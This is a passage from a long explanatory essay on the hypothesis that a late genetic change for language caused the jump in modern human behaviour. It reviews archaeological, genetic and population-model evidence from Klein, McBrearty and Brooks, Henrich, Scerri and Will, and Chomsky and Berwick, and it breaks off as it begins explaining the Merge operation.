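# The hypothesis that a late genetic change for language caused the jump in human capability

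## The claim, the timeline and the genetics needed to judge it

The late-mutation hypothesis is a family of proposals about how humans came to have language, art and complex technology. Its supporters hold that one or a few genetic changes gave people modern language after *Homo sapiens* split from the line leading to the Neanderthals, and that the rest of modern behaviour followed. Archaeologists, linguists and geneticists have each come to the idea in their own way.

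The hypothesis tries to explain why modern behaviour seems to have appeared long after modern anatomy. Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, pointed out that human brains had reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago, and that people with modern or nearly modern skeletons were living in Africa at least 100,000 years ago. In his reading of the archaeology, however, those people lived much as the Neanderthals did. Ornaments, standardised bone tools and fast-changing styles of stone tool, which archaeologists group together as behavioural modernity, appeared together only between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Klein attributed the delay to a late change in the brain's internal organisation. He conceded that this would be very hard to test, because a fossil skull shows the size of a brain but almost nothing of its wiring.

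Fossil evidence has widened the gap to be explained since he wrote. The oldest skulls that most researchers now assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are more than 300,000 years old, and their brains were already as large as some living people's. But as the review *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* (2018) notes, the Jebel Irhoud braincases are long and low where ours are round, so the shape of the brain, and possibly the way it worked, continued to change within our species after the brain reached full size.

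### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Human behaviour changed abruptly and late, about 50,000 years ago in Klein's version.
2. Better language caused the change in behaviour.
3. A genetic change of about the same date made the better language possible.
4. That genetic change was one mutation, or very few.
5. So a small change in the brain produced a large jump in capability.

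Premise 5 is really the conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the first four premises alone. A tiny change in DNA can have a large effect on the brain, since one altered letter in a gene that controls many other genes could redirect the growth of whole regions. The inference from "one mutation" to "a small change in the brain" therefore needs separate support. Premise 2 is also vulnerable, because spoken language leaves no direct archaeological trace. Klein inferred new "cognitive and communicative abilities" from artefacts.

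Few people defend all five premises equally strongly. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, builds mainly on premise 1. In 1995 he wrote of a neural change. By 2002 his theory was more specific, and Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* describes it as a genetic mutation that gave humans the capacity for language. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick start from the theory of grammar and rely mainly on premise 4. They argue that a single mutation gave humans Merge, the operation that combines two linguistic items into a set, which can itself be combined again without limit. The geneticist Svante Pääbo and his colleagues supplied the best-known candidate gene, FOXP2, in 2002. People who study artificial intelligence cite the question because of premise 5. If a minor change to the brain made humans so much more capable, a minor change to the design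 of an AI system might cause a similar jump.

### Late, single and sufficient

Discussions of the hypothesis often treat the claims that the genetic change was late, single and sufficient as one claim, but any of the three can be true while the other two are false. "Late" means that the change came after the split from the Neanderthals, and in Klein's version long after it. "Single" means one mutation or very few. "Sufficient" means that the change was enough to produce the new behaviour without denser populations, a more favourable climate or slowly accumulated know-how.

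Over the last 100,000 years, hundreds of genetic variants, each with a slight effect on memory or hearing, could have become more common because people were already talking and the better talkers raised more children. That change would be late, but it would not be single, and it could hardly have been sufficient to start people talking, because the talking came first. The commentary *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* uses this possibility to challenge Klein on whether changes in the human genome are a cause of cultural innovation or a consequence of it.

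A genetic change could be single without having the claim's other features. For example, one mutation could have given Merge to the common ancestor of humans and Neanderthals, whose descendants then needed several hundred thousand years of further change before anyone could hold a conversation. Such an early date is plausible. Scientific American's *How did humans evolve language?* reports on research that links language to regions of the genome older than the split between the two lines.

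Klein himself offers a possible example of a genetic change that was sufficient on its own. He linked the earliest stone tools then known, a little over two million years old, to brain growth in early *Homo*. If bigger brains were enough to bring about toolmaking, so was the genetic change behind them. But that change was very old and presumably involved many genes.

The claims should be judged separately because evidence against one may not count against the others. Proof that a favoured gene variant is half a million years old would count against the claim that this variant arose late, but not against the claim that a single mutation was responsible. A calculation of the odds of rare mutations helps assess the single-mutation claim, but not whether culture also contributed.

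### A short timeline

The date ranges below are wide because dates from DNA depend on assumed mutation rates and generation lengths, and dates from fossils depend on which fossils have been found so far.

- **Split from the chimpanzee line: 8 to 4 million years ago.** Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate 6.3 to 5.5 million years. *Generation Length*, a 2026 review, gives 6 to 4 million as the range that geneticists generally accept, but favours an older date. When Langergraber and colleagues measured the ages at which chimpanzees and gorillas actually become parents, they found longer generations than earlier work had assumed, which pushed the split back to 8 to 7 million years.
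- **Split from the line of the Neanderthals and Denisovans: 825,000 to 550,000 years ago.** The Denisovans were an Asian sister group of the Neanderthals. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, use the range 765,000 to 550,000. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, adopts a newer estimate of 825,000 to 694,000.
- **Earliest *Homo sapiens*: more than 300,000 years ago.** This is the Jebel Irhoud date, and it depends on counting those long-skulled people as members of the species. In eastern Africa the oldest known fossil is Omo I from Ethiopia, for which *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (2022) gives a minimum age of 233,000 years, give or take 22,000.
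- **Deepest splits among living people: 310,000 to 120,000 years ago.** The oldest branch leads to the Khoe-San, the Indigenous peoples of southern Africa. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, date the separation of ancient southern Africans from everyone else to between 310,000 and 240,000 years ago. The review *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* (2024) gives 300,000 to 200,000 for the Khoe-San branch. Ragsdale and colleagues (2023), in *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, arrive at only 135,000 to 120,000, because their model has ancestral groups that stayed in contact for hundreds of thousands of years beforehand.
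- **Main spread out of Africa: about 70,000 to 50,000 years ago.** Klein put it at 60,000 to 50,000. Modern or nearly modern people had reached what is now Israel much earlier, between about 110,000 and 80,000 years ago, but on Klein's account they spread no further.

Two entries on this list pose a problem for a mutation 50,000 years ago. All living populations have language, and on every estimate above some of them had begun to separate long before that date. A mutation that arose in one population 50,000 years ago would therefore have had to spread to the others. This looks difficult for southern Africa, where Jakobsson and colleagues find no sign of genes flowing in from the north until about 1,400 years ago. They allow that genes may have flowed out of the south, perhaps as early as 70,000 years ago, so a mutation that began there could have spread north. A very useful allele can also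 spread between populations through migrants too few to show up in genome-wide averages. A change that came before the deepest splits would not have had to cross between populations at all.

Reich also reviews evidence that people on our side of the Neanderthal split interbred with the ancestors of Neanderthals some 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, contributing about 5 per cent of Neanderthal DNA. A variant found in Neanderthals could therefore have arisen on the human line after the split, so its presence there would not by itself prove that it was older than the split.

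### How an allele spreads

Stanford Magazine quotes Klein as saying that fossils do not show when speech began, and that identifying and dating some of the genes behind modern cognition would help. Interpreting such dates requires a little population genetics, and one hypothetical example will cover most of it.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people who choose their mates at random, each person carries two copies of an ordinary chromosome, so any stretch of it exists in 20,000 copies. In one child, a copying error, or mutation, has turned a G into an A at one position in the DNA. The position now has two alleles, or alternative versions: the ancestral allele G in 19,999 copies, and the derived allele A in one.

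Most new alleles vanish, even useful ones. If the first carrier has two children, the chance that neither inherits the A is one in four. Suppose the A gives its carriers, on average, one per cent more children than other people have. Geneticists write this advantage as a selection coefficient, *s* = 0.01. Fixation is the point at which all 20,000 copies are A. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that puts the chance of fixation at about 1 per cent. The older textbook rule, twice *s*, gives 2 per cent. With no advantage, the chance would be one in 20,000. The advantage makes fixation far more likely, but the allele still disappears at least 98 times in 100.

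An allele that escapes early loss by chance spreads by compound growth. At *s* = 0.01, the ratio of A copies to G copies rises by one per cent a generation and doubles about every 70 generations, or roughly every 2,000 years if a generation lasts 25 to 30 years. If two copies of the A bring twice the benefit of one, the allele takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 to 60,000 years, to go from a single copy to near-fixation. Alleles that happen to spread quickly at first take less time. To reach near-fixation in 10,000 years at a steady rate, the allele would need an advantage of 5 or 6 per cent.

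People find partners nearby rather than at random, and some leave many children while others leave none. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would show the same random change in allele frequencies as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the actual population. De Boer and colleagues take 10,000 to 15,000 as the upper limit for the period when Merge would have arisen, with a drop to hundreds about 140,000 years ago. Jakobsson and colleagues estimate as many as 30,000 for the southern African line about 200,000 years ago. Effective size matters because chance has more effect in a small population, where an allele with a slight advantage may fare little better than one with none.

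Geneticists date the allele using the DNA around it. The first A arose on one chromosome, next to that chromosome's other variants. A run of neighbouring variants inherited together is a haplotype. As the A spreads, its haplotype spreads with it, but chromosomes exchange segments each generation, which shortens the shared run. If the A reaches fixation quickly, the run has little time to shorten, and everyone ends up with nearly the same DNA for some distance on either side. Geneticists call this process a selective sweep. New mutations, each rare at first, then build up in the uniform stretch and the pattern gradually fades, so a recent sweep is easier to detect than an old one.

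Researchers can easily mistake a variant for a fixed one, since no one has sequenced everybody. Jakobsson and colleagues cite an earlier check of 113 protein-altering variants that researchers had believed every living person shared and a Neanderthal lacked. In a sample of just 25 Khoe-San people, 24 of the 113 varied.

The effect of the A depends on where it lies. If it is in the part of a gene that codes for a protein, it may alter the protein. If it is in a stretch of DNA that controls the gene, it may make a regulatory change, which alters when, where or how much the body uses the gene but leaves the protein the same. Two populations can therefore have the same protein but use it differently in building the brain, so finding the human version of a protein in Neanderthals does not settle whether its gene worked the same way in both.

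## Klein's neural mutation and the archaeology of modern behaviour

The claim that human behaviour changed abruptly and late rests largely on Klein's reading of the archaeology. In his 1995 paper, Klein listed ten developments that archaeologists can detect from 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. They include the ornaments, bone tools and fast-changing tool styles already mentioned. People also buried their dead more elaborately, laid out camps with built hearths and shelters, and carried good stone over scores or even hundreds of kilometres. They fished, moved into the coldest parts of Eurasia, and for the first time lived at densities close to those of recent hunter-gatherers.

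Much of the richest evidence comes from Europe. Mellars, in *The Emergence of Biologically Modern Populations in Europe*, links a burst of cultural innovation there, 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, to the arrival of a new population. But Europe would show a sudden change even if the newcomers had developed their habits over 100,000 years somewhere else. The claim of abruptness therefore depends on evidence from Africa, where Klein agreed that modern behaviour began. The oldest securely dated ornaments he could cite were ostrich-eggshell beads from Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya, about 46,000 years old.

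Klein argued that bodies and behaviour changed slowly and more or less together until about 50,000 years ago, after which behaviour changed faster and faster while bodies hardly changed. Earlier advances in toolmaking had roughly coincided with bigger brains, so he thought the simplest explanation for the latest advance was another change in the brain, this time in its wiring. He suggested that this change gave people rapid speech with full grammar, though he called the hard evidence for it "circumstantial and fragmentary".

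Klein also considered a rival explanation, that people had long had modern abilities and some social or technical change brought them out. He rejected it as more circular than his own because it doesn't explain why society or technology changed so suddenly. He has a point, since a mutation is an accident and needs no further cause. But for the same reason, a mutation could explain a sudden change at any date in any species, so the mutation hypothesis needs independent evidence.

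Earlier brain growth is a poor precedent for the later jump in human capability. A reviewer of *The Dawn of Human Culture*, Klein's 2002 book with the science writer Blake Edgar, noted in American Scientist (2002) that brains grew to three times the size of an ape's while toolkits stayed almost the same for hundreds of thousands of years at a time. The reviewer added that average brain size had fallen slightly before culture took off.

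In August 2002 Klein got what looked like independent support. Pääbo told Nicholas Wade of the New York Times (2002) that the human version of FOXP2 was less than 120,000 years old and that this fitted Klein's theory. Klein was pleased but fairly careful, telling Stanford Magazine that the result showed there *could* have been genetic changes in cognition after the brain reached modern size, which he now put at about 500,000 years ago. He also predicted that geneticists would find more such genes, some of them very old, but that the last cognitively important changes would date from roughly 50,000 years ago. A date of "less than 120,000 years" was compatible with that prediction but did not favour it. UC Davis' *Study Challenges Role of Speech Gene in Evolution of Human Language* reports that later researchers found no sign of the recent selection on which the date was based.

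### Older finds in Africa

Two years before the FOXP2 result, the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks attacked the idea of a sudden change in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They went through the African record trait by trait and found blades, bone tools, fishing, ground pigment and long-distance movement of stone tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, at sites far apart in space and time. They concluded that Africans had put modern behaviour together piece by piece, starting with the Middle Stone Age some 300,000 to 250,000 years ago, and had later taken it to other continents. Klein also thought that modern behaviour began in Africa, so they disagreed mainly about how quickly it developed.

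Archaeologists have since made many more finds, some much better dated. The ages below for Katanda, Klasies River and Blombos come from *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009). Kyle Brown, Curtis Marean and colleagues reported the heated stone from Pinnacle Point in 2009, Pierre-Jean Texier and colleagues the Diepkloof eggshell in 2010, and El Mehdi Sehasseh and colleagues the Bizmoune beads in 2021.

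| Site | Find | Age in years | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle Point, South Africa | Silcrete, a fine-grained rock, heated so that it flakes better | About 164,000; common by 72,000 | Toolmakers controlled fire and planned several steps ahead |
| Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | Pierced sea-snail shells, worn by stringing | About 150,000 to 142,000 | People wore ornaments to tell others who they were |
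| Katanda, Democratic Republic of Congo | Barbed bone points and fish remains | About 90,000 | People fished with specialised bone weapons |
| Blombos Cave, South Africa | Ochre engraved with cross-hatching, shell beads, bone awls | About 75,000 | Abstract designs and jewellery had agreed meanings |
| Klasies River, South Africa | Small stone blades in standard shapes | About 70,000 to 65,000 | Toolmakers fitted stone parts to handles, following set designs |
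| Diepkloof, South Africa | Ostrich eggshell engraved with a few repeated patterns | About 60,000 | A community kept to shared rules of design for generations |

Some interpretations are safer than others. Beads are good evidence that people cared how others saw them, because a shell with a worn hole has little other use. The cross-hatching on the Blombos ochre is clearly deliberate, but nobody knows whether it stood for anything. Researchers at first took heated silcrete as a sign of sophisticated planning because Brown and colleagues thought toolmakers had buried the stone under a fire and warmed it slowly. Patrick Schmidt and others have since argued that the toolmakers could have put it in the embers, which would take much less foresight.

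Even so, the finds are hard to reconcile with a population that lacked the capacity for symbols until 50,000 years ago. Klein responded with arguments about the finds' rarity, dating and context.

Klein thought that supposed art from before 50,000 years ago was so rare and crude that error could explain it. Small objects slip down into older layers without excavators noticing, and given enough time, animals, natural wear and idle scratching will produce a few things that look like art. He would accept only "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from well-documented contexts. By 2000 he also wanted the contexts to be deeply stratified and sealed, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout that quotes him.

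Katanda was the find that troubled Klein most in 1995. Its barbed points were clearly patterned and numerous enough to take seriously, and they were dated to between 155,000 and 90,000 years ago. Klein had co-written the paper that reported the dates. He conceded that if they were right, modern behaviour and modern anatomy might have appeared together at or before 100,000 years ago, and he would need another explanation for why people stayed in Africa so long afterwards. He doubted the dates because larger collections from other African sites of apparently the same age contained no shaped bone and no sign of fishing.

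Diepkloof seems to meet his standard. Texier and colleagues eventually counted more than 400 engraved fragments across several layers, with the same few patterns recurring. Laboratories disagree about the layers' exact age, but fragments slipping between layers and accidental scratching can't account for hundreds of matching designs.

Klein's later reply is harder to refute with an archaeological find. Stone Pages (2009) quotes a 2008 paper in which he described the behaviours that appeared 50,000 years ago as a package that helped people survive and reproduce, and so as a sign of evolutionary change rather than "mere historical change". On this view, a bead tradition that came and went without raising human numbers doesn't count as such a sign. But Klein originally made a claim about what people before 50,000 years ago were able to do. His reply is about how much those abilities helped them,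 and a population can fail to thrive for many reasons besides its brains.

Australia is also a problem for Klein's hypothesis. People had to cross 80 to 100 kilometres of open sea to get there, and Klein thought it hard to deny modern abilities to anyone who could build boats for that. In 1995 he was already worried by dates of up to 60,000 years ago from northern Australia. In 2017 Chris Clarkson and colleagues redated one of the sites he had discussed, now called Madjedbebe, to about 65,000 years ago. Others dispute that date too. If it is correct, people had reached Australia some 15,000 years before Klein's proposed mutation.

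### Neanderthal ornaments, art and speech

If Neanderthals made ornaments and art, that is another problem for Klein's hypothesis. The ability must then have existed before their lineage split from ours, evolved twice, or reached them through interbreeding. Only interbreeding leaves much room for a change that first arose in *Homo sapiens* after the split, and the change would have to be old enough to have passed to Neanderthals.

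In 1995 the main evidence was the Châtelperronian, a style of toolmaking found in France and northern Spain and dated to between 42,000 and 36,000 years ago. At the Grotte du Renne, a cave at Arcy-sur-Cure, excavators had found Châtelperronian tools with shaped bone, pendants, the postholes of probable huts, and three teeth that looked Neanderthal. At Saint-Césaire a partial Neanderthal skeleton lay among the same kind of tools. Klein called the Châtelperronian "a major puzzle". He suspected that Neanderthals had copied newly arrived modern humans, but he couldn't see why, if they could copy, they hadn't done so more widely and survived.

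Researchers have argued about the Grotte du Renne ever since. In 2010 Thomas Higham and colleagues radiocarbon-dated the ornament layers and got such scattered results that they suspected objects had moved between layers. Two years later Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues got much more orderly dates and argued that Neanderthals had made the ornaments, and in 2016 Frido Welker and colleagues used ancient proteins to identify Neanderthal bone fragments from the same layers. Even if Neanderthals made the pendants, they may have got the idea from *Homo sapiens*. Copying and wearing a pendant still takes some understanding of what pendants are for, but it is weaker evidence than inventing one.

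Older finds avoid that problem, because there were no modern humans around for Neanderthals to copy. At Krapina in Croatia, Neanderthals cut and apparently strung eagle talons about 130,000 years ago. João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico have long argued that Neanderthal pigments, pierced shells and burials refute the idea that only *Homo sapiens* used symbols (*Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, American Scientist, 2011).

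Cave art has caused the sharpest dispute. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues reported that red markings in three Spanish caves were more than 64,000 years old, well before modern humans are known to have reached Spain. They dated the thin mineral crusts on top of the paint, which must be younger than the paint itself. The crusts trap uranium from water, and the uranium decays into thorium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives a crust's age. Critics objected that if water later washes out some of the uranium, the crust will look older than it is. Hoffmann's team answered that they had taken several samples through the thickness of each crust, and that the layers closer to the paint were older, as expected.

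In 2023, Jean-Claude Marquet and colleagues published a case that doesn't depend on uranium dating. They studied lines drawn with fingers in the soft walls of La Roche-Cotard, a cave in the Loire valley. Sediment blocked the entrance about 57,000 years ago, and the only stone tools inside were of a kind that Neanderthals made in the region. The markings are organised and deliberate, although nobody can tell whether they meant anything.

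Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson went further in *On the antiquity of language* (2013), arguing that Neanderthals had something close to modern speech and language, and that they and modern humans inherited it from a common ancestor about half a million years ago. They cited a Neanderthal hyoid, the small bone that anchors the tongue, which looks much like ours. Ear bones from Neanderthal ancestors in Spain suggest hearing tuned to the frequencies of speech. The canal for the nerves that help control breathing is as wide in Neanderthals as in us, but narrower in a much older *Homo erectus*. Neanderthals also had the same FOXP2 protein as us, and they passed on stoneworking methods that are hard to teach without words.

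Robert Berwick, Marc Hauser and Ian Tattersall replied in the same year that none of this reveals grammar. They are right, because a parrot can produce speech sounds without syntax, and people who sign have full syntax without using the voice. So the anatomy counts much more against Klein's suggestion, which was about rapid speech, than against Chomsky's, which is about how the mind combines words.

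### Having an ability and leaving traces of it

Both sides have treated artefacts as evidence of mental ability, but the presence of an artefact is stronger evidence than its absence. If people made beads 140,000 years ago, they had the ability to do so, whereas people who left no beads may have lacked the ability, the wish or the right shells, or may have decorated themselves with things that rot. Writing, for example, did not exist 10,000 years ago, but children from any living population can learn to read, including those whose ancestors never had a script.

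Klein's argument relies on the absence of early signs of modern behaviour, which can be good evidence if archaeologists have looked in enough places. Suppose that people with modern minds left a durable sign of it at one site in twenty. The chance of finding no sign at ten sites would then be about 60 per cent, but at a hundred sites it would be under 1 per cent. This calculation treats each site as an independent test. If everyone in a region painted their skin and carved wood, which rarely survive, every site there would lack durable signs for the same reason.

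The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes (2024) catalogued the belongings of three recent African hunter-gatherer groups, whose language and thought are as modern as anyone's, and found that these belongings would leave very little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. The groups own few things, and the parts that survive best tend to come from practical tools. He quotes the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who answered this kind of argument by saying it seems unlikely that people would have put symbols on skin, ice and sand for thousands of years and never on bone or stone. Mithen's reply is a reasonable objection to explaining a total absence of symbols this way, but it is weaker when applied to the African record as archaeologists now know it, in which symbols on stone and shell appear, disappear and reappear.

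John Shea, an archaeologist who also makes stone tools, objects to sorting early people into modern and premodern. In American Scientist, he points out that living people who need a quick edge sometimes knock flakes off river pebbles and produce tools that nobody could tell from those of *Homo habilis*. He compared stone-working methods at eastern African sites dated from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago, using a simple scheme of five techniques. He found wide variation throughout, with neither the break near 50,000 years ago that Klein's hypothesis predicts nor the accumulation of new techniques expected if modern behaviour had built up steadily. The scheme is crude, as Shea acknowledges, and stone tools are only indirect evidence of language. Still, his study is one of the few attempts to compare the earliest members of our species with later ones in the same region on the same measure.

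A new ability may also take a long time to show. The 2002 reviewer in American Scientist accused Klein and Edgar of the "Fallacy of Instant Consequences", the assumption that language must have produced modern behaviour as soon as it appeared. The reviewer thought that language did bring about the cultural explosion, but that it had arisen more than 100,000 years ago, among people too few and too scattered for their inventions to accumulate. Tattersall (2008), in *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, also dates the ability earlier than the behaviour. He argues that new behaviour came in bursts that did not coincide with new anatomy, and that the brain had its new abilities well before people found a use for them. He too proposes a sudden biological change, but he places it at the origin of the species, long before Klein's date.

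### Population size as an alternative

If people had the ability early, something else must explain why they used it only sporadically at first and much more later. Powell and colleagues proposed that the explanation was the number of people who could learn from one another. Their model builds on one that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004, which is easier to follow.

In Henrich's model everyone has a score for some skill, such as making barbed points. Each learner in a new generation copies the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies fall short. The average shortfall, α, is larger for skills that are harder to learn. But learners also vary, because they make mistakes and have ideas of their own, and β measures the spread. Occasionally one of them outdoes the master and becomes the new model for everyone else. The more learners there are, the more often this happens.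 Written with *z* for the average score and *N* for the number of people in the learning pool, the change per generation is:

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The skill improves when the right-hand side is above zero, which requires a pool larger than *N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577). If β is 1, the pool needed is about 11 people for a fairly easy skill with α = 3, about 83 for α = 5, and about 616 for α = 7. A small band can therefore keep simple skills indefinitely but will gradually lose difficult ones, even though its members are as clever as anyone else.

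Powell and colleagues made this more realistic. Their simulated people live in separate groups, as hunter-gatherers do, and some migrate. Children first learn from a parent and may then improve by copying another adult. They are more likely to choose adults who perform better. Every run starts with all adults at a skill score of 10 and lasts 100 generations. The team averaged 100 runs for each setting.

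Contact between groups mattered more than the total number of people. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, but packing them closer together raised the level of skill. Longer-range migration also raised it, much as larger groups did, and helped most with the hardest skills. When the team divided their simulated world into a crowded half and a half with a tenth of the density, the crowded half stayed more skilled for the whole run, although people could move freely between the two. Two neighbouring populations with identical brains could therefore leave very different archaeological records.

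To compare this with the real record, the team needed a threshold. They took Europe 45,000 years ago as a place where density was just high enough, and used mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, to estimate an effective population of about 2,900, or one person per 3,000 square kilometres. They then asked when other regions had reached the same density:

- **Sub-Saharan Africa:** about 101,000 years ago, not long before the run of finds at Katanda, Blombos and Klasies River.
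- **The Middle East and North Africa:** about 40,000 years ago, close to the archaeological date.
- **Southern Asia:** about 52,000 years ago, against archaeological evidence from about 30,000.
- **Northern and central Asia:** about 40,000 years ago, against about 22,000 for the first site with the full range of modern traits.

That makes two successes and two failures. Europe doesn't count as either, because the team used it to set the threshold. The threshold is very uncertain, since the 95 per cent range for the European population runs from 280 to nearly 16,000. The model also ought to explain why modern traits largely vanished from southern Africa between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, but the genetic estimates show no fall in population then. Powell and colleagues suggest that a worsening climate broke up populations and that estimates based on DNA from a single source might not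 show this. That is possible, but they have no direct evidence for it.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, challenged both the assumptions of the population-size explanation and its fit with the evidence. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappeared when learners copied only their parents or followed the majority, and they argued that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from parents. They also objected that a group losing its best net-makers need not give up nets, since it could practise more or accept a smaller catch now that it has fewer people to feed. When they replaced the mitochondrial estimates of population size with newer ones from many parts of the genome, the fit got worse. In the newer estimates, African populations were shrinking when modern traits appeared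 there, and Europe's was at its lowest at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, the period of cave painting and carved figurines.

Henrich, Powell and seven colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the studies Vaesen cited describe children who learn from their parents first and then switch to someone better, as the model assumes. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. Henrich and his colleagues also pointed out that his original paper had allowed for parental learning. If only a fraction *p* of learners copy the best person, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*, so skill changes more slowly but the critical population size stays the same.

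The algebra is correct, but it rests on a generous assumption. If *p* is zero, the average skill never changes, so children who copy their parents match them exactly on average. That is an odd exception in a model of imperfect copying. If children also lost a little skill when copying a parent, a population that rarely copied anyone outside the family would need to be larger to keep a difficult skill.

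The two sides also disagree about real societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause of complex culture, such as a risky environment. Only two found the predicted link with population size, one of them in ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania. Henrich and colleagues replied that many of the negative studies had counted only the members of one tribe, when they should have counted everyone who shares know-how, including the neighbours those members learn from. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups did better at keeping and improving a skill. In a further reply, Vaesen and colleagues dismissed this defence as "red herrings".

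Henrich's distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory much harder to apply to the Stone Age. Nobody can count how many people learned from one another 70,000 years ago, and the genetic population sizes that Powell used reflect that number even less closely than a census would. The model is better seen as proof that complex culture can appear, vanish and return with no change in anyone's brain, though it doesn't establish that this happened.

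The model's problems do little to support Klein's hypothesis. He and his colleagues looked for signs that larger populations caused either the early flashes of complex behaviour in South Africa or the change 50,000 years ago, and Vaesen reports that they found none. But ruling out larger populations wouldn't establish that a mutation was responsible, because risk, climate and contact between groups remain possible explanations. Powell's team never claimed to have excluded a biological change. Their model assumes that people can invent and improve things, and doesn't explain how they gained that ability.

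Klein's theory is close to Powell's in linking modern behaviour to population density. In 1995 Klein listed higher density among the results of modern behaviour, whereas Powell counts it among the causes. Both could be right, since better tools feed a larger population, which in turn retains better tools. This feedback could turn a modest initial change, genetic or otherwise, into a steep rise in capability. The rise would look even steeper to an archaeologist because more people leave more rubbish.

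### Genes that follow culture

Genetic change could be part of such a loop. In their 2013 commentary *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*, the geneticist Simon Fisher, who helped discover the role of FOXP2 in speech, and the science writer Matt Ridley challenged Klein on cause and effect. Their clearest example is milk. Most adult mammals can't digest it, but some human populations carry mutations that let them. Those mutations spread because people were already keeping dairy animals, so the mutations didn't cause dairy farming.

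Fisher and Ridley apply the same reasoning to FOXP2. If the human version gives finer control over sequences of sounds, it would have helped an ancestor that already spoke far more than one that did not. They therefore think it unlikely that FOXP2 started speech. They add that the human version may have spread for reasons unrelated to speech, because the gene has other functions.

Most of Fisher and Ridley's examples come from the last 10,000 years, when farming changed diets and diseases very quickly. For earlier periods they rely on Richard Wrangham's disputed proposal that cooking reshaped the human gut some two million years ago. *Gene-culture coevolution in the age of genomics* similarly notes that theory suggests culture had profound effects on human genes in deep history, but that nobody yet knows the extent of those effects. Fisher and Ridley therefore show that a matching date can't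 settle whether the genetic change or language came first, without showing that language did.

Their argument is also compatible with a modest version of Klein's idea. A late mutation that spread because people were already talking could still have made them much better at it, with large effects on everything else they did.

### Where archaeologists now stand

Recent work has moved away from both Klein's hypothesis and the steady build-up that McBrearty and Brooks proposed. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African Middle Stone Age region by region. They found no point at which a full "modernity package" appears, and think archaeologists should drop the concept. They also found no gradual accumulation across the continent. Innovations appear at different times in different regions, last for different lengths of time and often lead to no further innovations,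 with long periods of little change in between. Scerri and Will conclude that people had similar mental abilities throughout and expressed them differently, depending above all on how large and well connected their populations were. They think it took many millennia before enough people were in contact for inventions to build reliably on one another.

Finds since then have made the traits on Klein's list look less like a set. In 2025 Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues described 27 bone tools from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania that are 1.5 million years old. These heavy, flaked pieces are unlike the needles and points Klein had in mind, but they show that working bone is not in itself a sign of a modern mind. In January 2026 Sven Isaksson and colleagues reported plant poison on 60,000-year-old stone arrow tips from Umhlatuzana in South Africa. A hunter who uses slow poison has to expect it to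 take effect hours after the shot and be ready to follow the animal. In the same month Adhi Agus Oktaviana and colleagues gave a minimum age of 67,800 years for a hand stencil on an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia. If *Homo sapiens* made it, as the team believes, people had brought art most of the way to Australia well before Klein's date.

The contrast that Klein started from still holds. Archaeologists find far more ornaments, art and varied tools from after 50,000 years ago than from before, and the change lasted. Scerri and Will accept this but deny that it points to a change in the brain, because people could already make beads, engrave ochre and poison arrows before then.

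The hypothesis is difficult to test because a supporter can always answer that some further, invisible improvement came later. If archaeologists date modern behaviour to 100,000 years ago, the supporter can move the mutation back as well. But the mutation was supposed to explain a sudden change 50,000 years ago. If it happened 50,000 or 100,000 years earlier, that change needs another explanation, probably the demographic or social kind that Klein rejected.

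Fossils might still offer a little evidence. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz measured the inside of fossil braincases and found that they reached their present round shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This timing fits Klein's hypothesis better than most of the archaeology does, although the change was gradual. But Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues argued in 2022 that a shrinking face could have altered the braincase without any change in the brain. Also, nobody has shown that a rounder brain works differently.

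Klein himself doubted that bones and artefacts would ever settle the question, and compared scientists to a jury that must decide on the weight of the evidence. Genetics offers a stricter test of his 2002 prediction, because a mutation that spread so recently should have left traces in the DNA of living people.

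## Merge and the argument that language had to appear in one step

Chomsky and Berwick argue from the structure of sentences that Merge, which they consider the core of grammar, is too simple to have evolved in stages. They rely much less than Klein does on bones and artefacts.

### How Merge builds a sentence

Merge takes two items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y}. It leaves both items as they were and puts them in no particular order, so {X, Y} and {Y, X} are the same set. Each item can be a single word or a set that Merge has already formed. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, illustrate the operation with the phrase "ate the apples". (The colleagues are Berwick and Chomsky.) With a subject added, the phrase becomes a sentence, "the boys ate the apples", in four steps:

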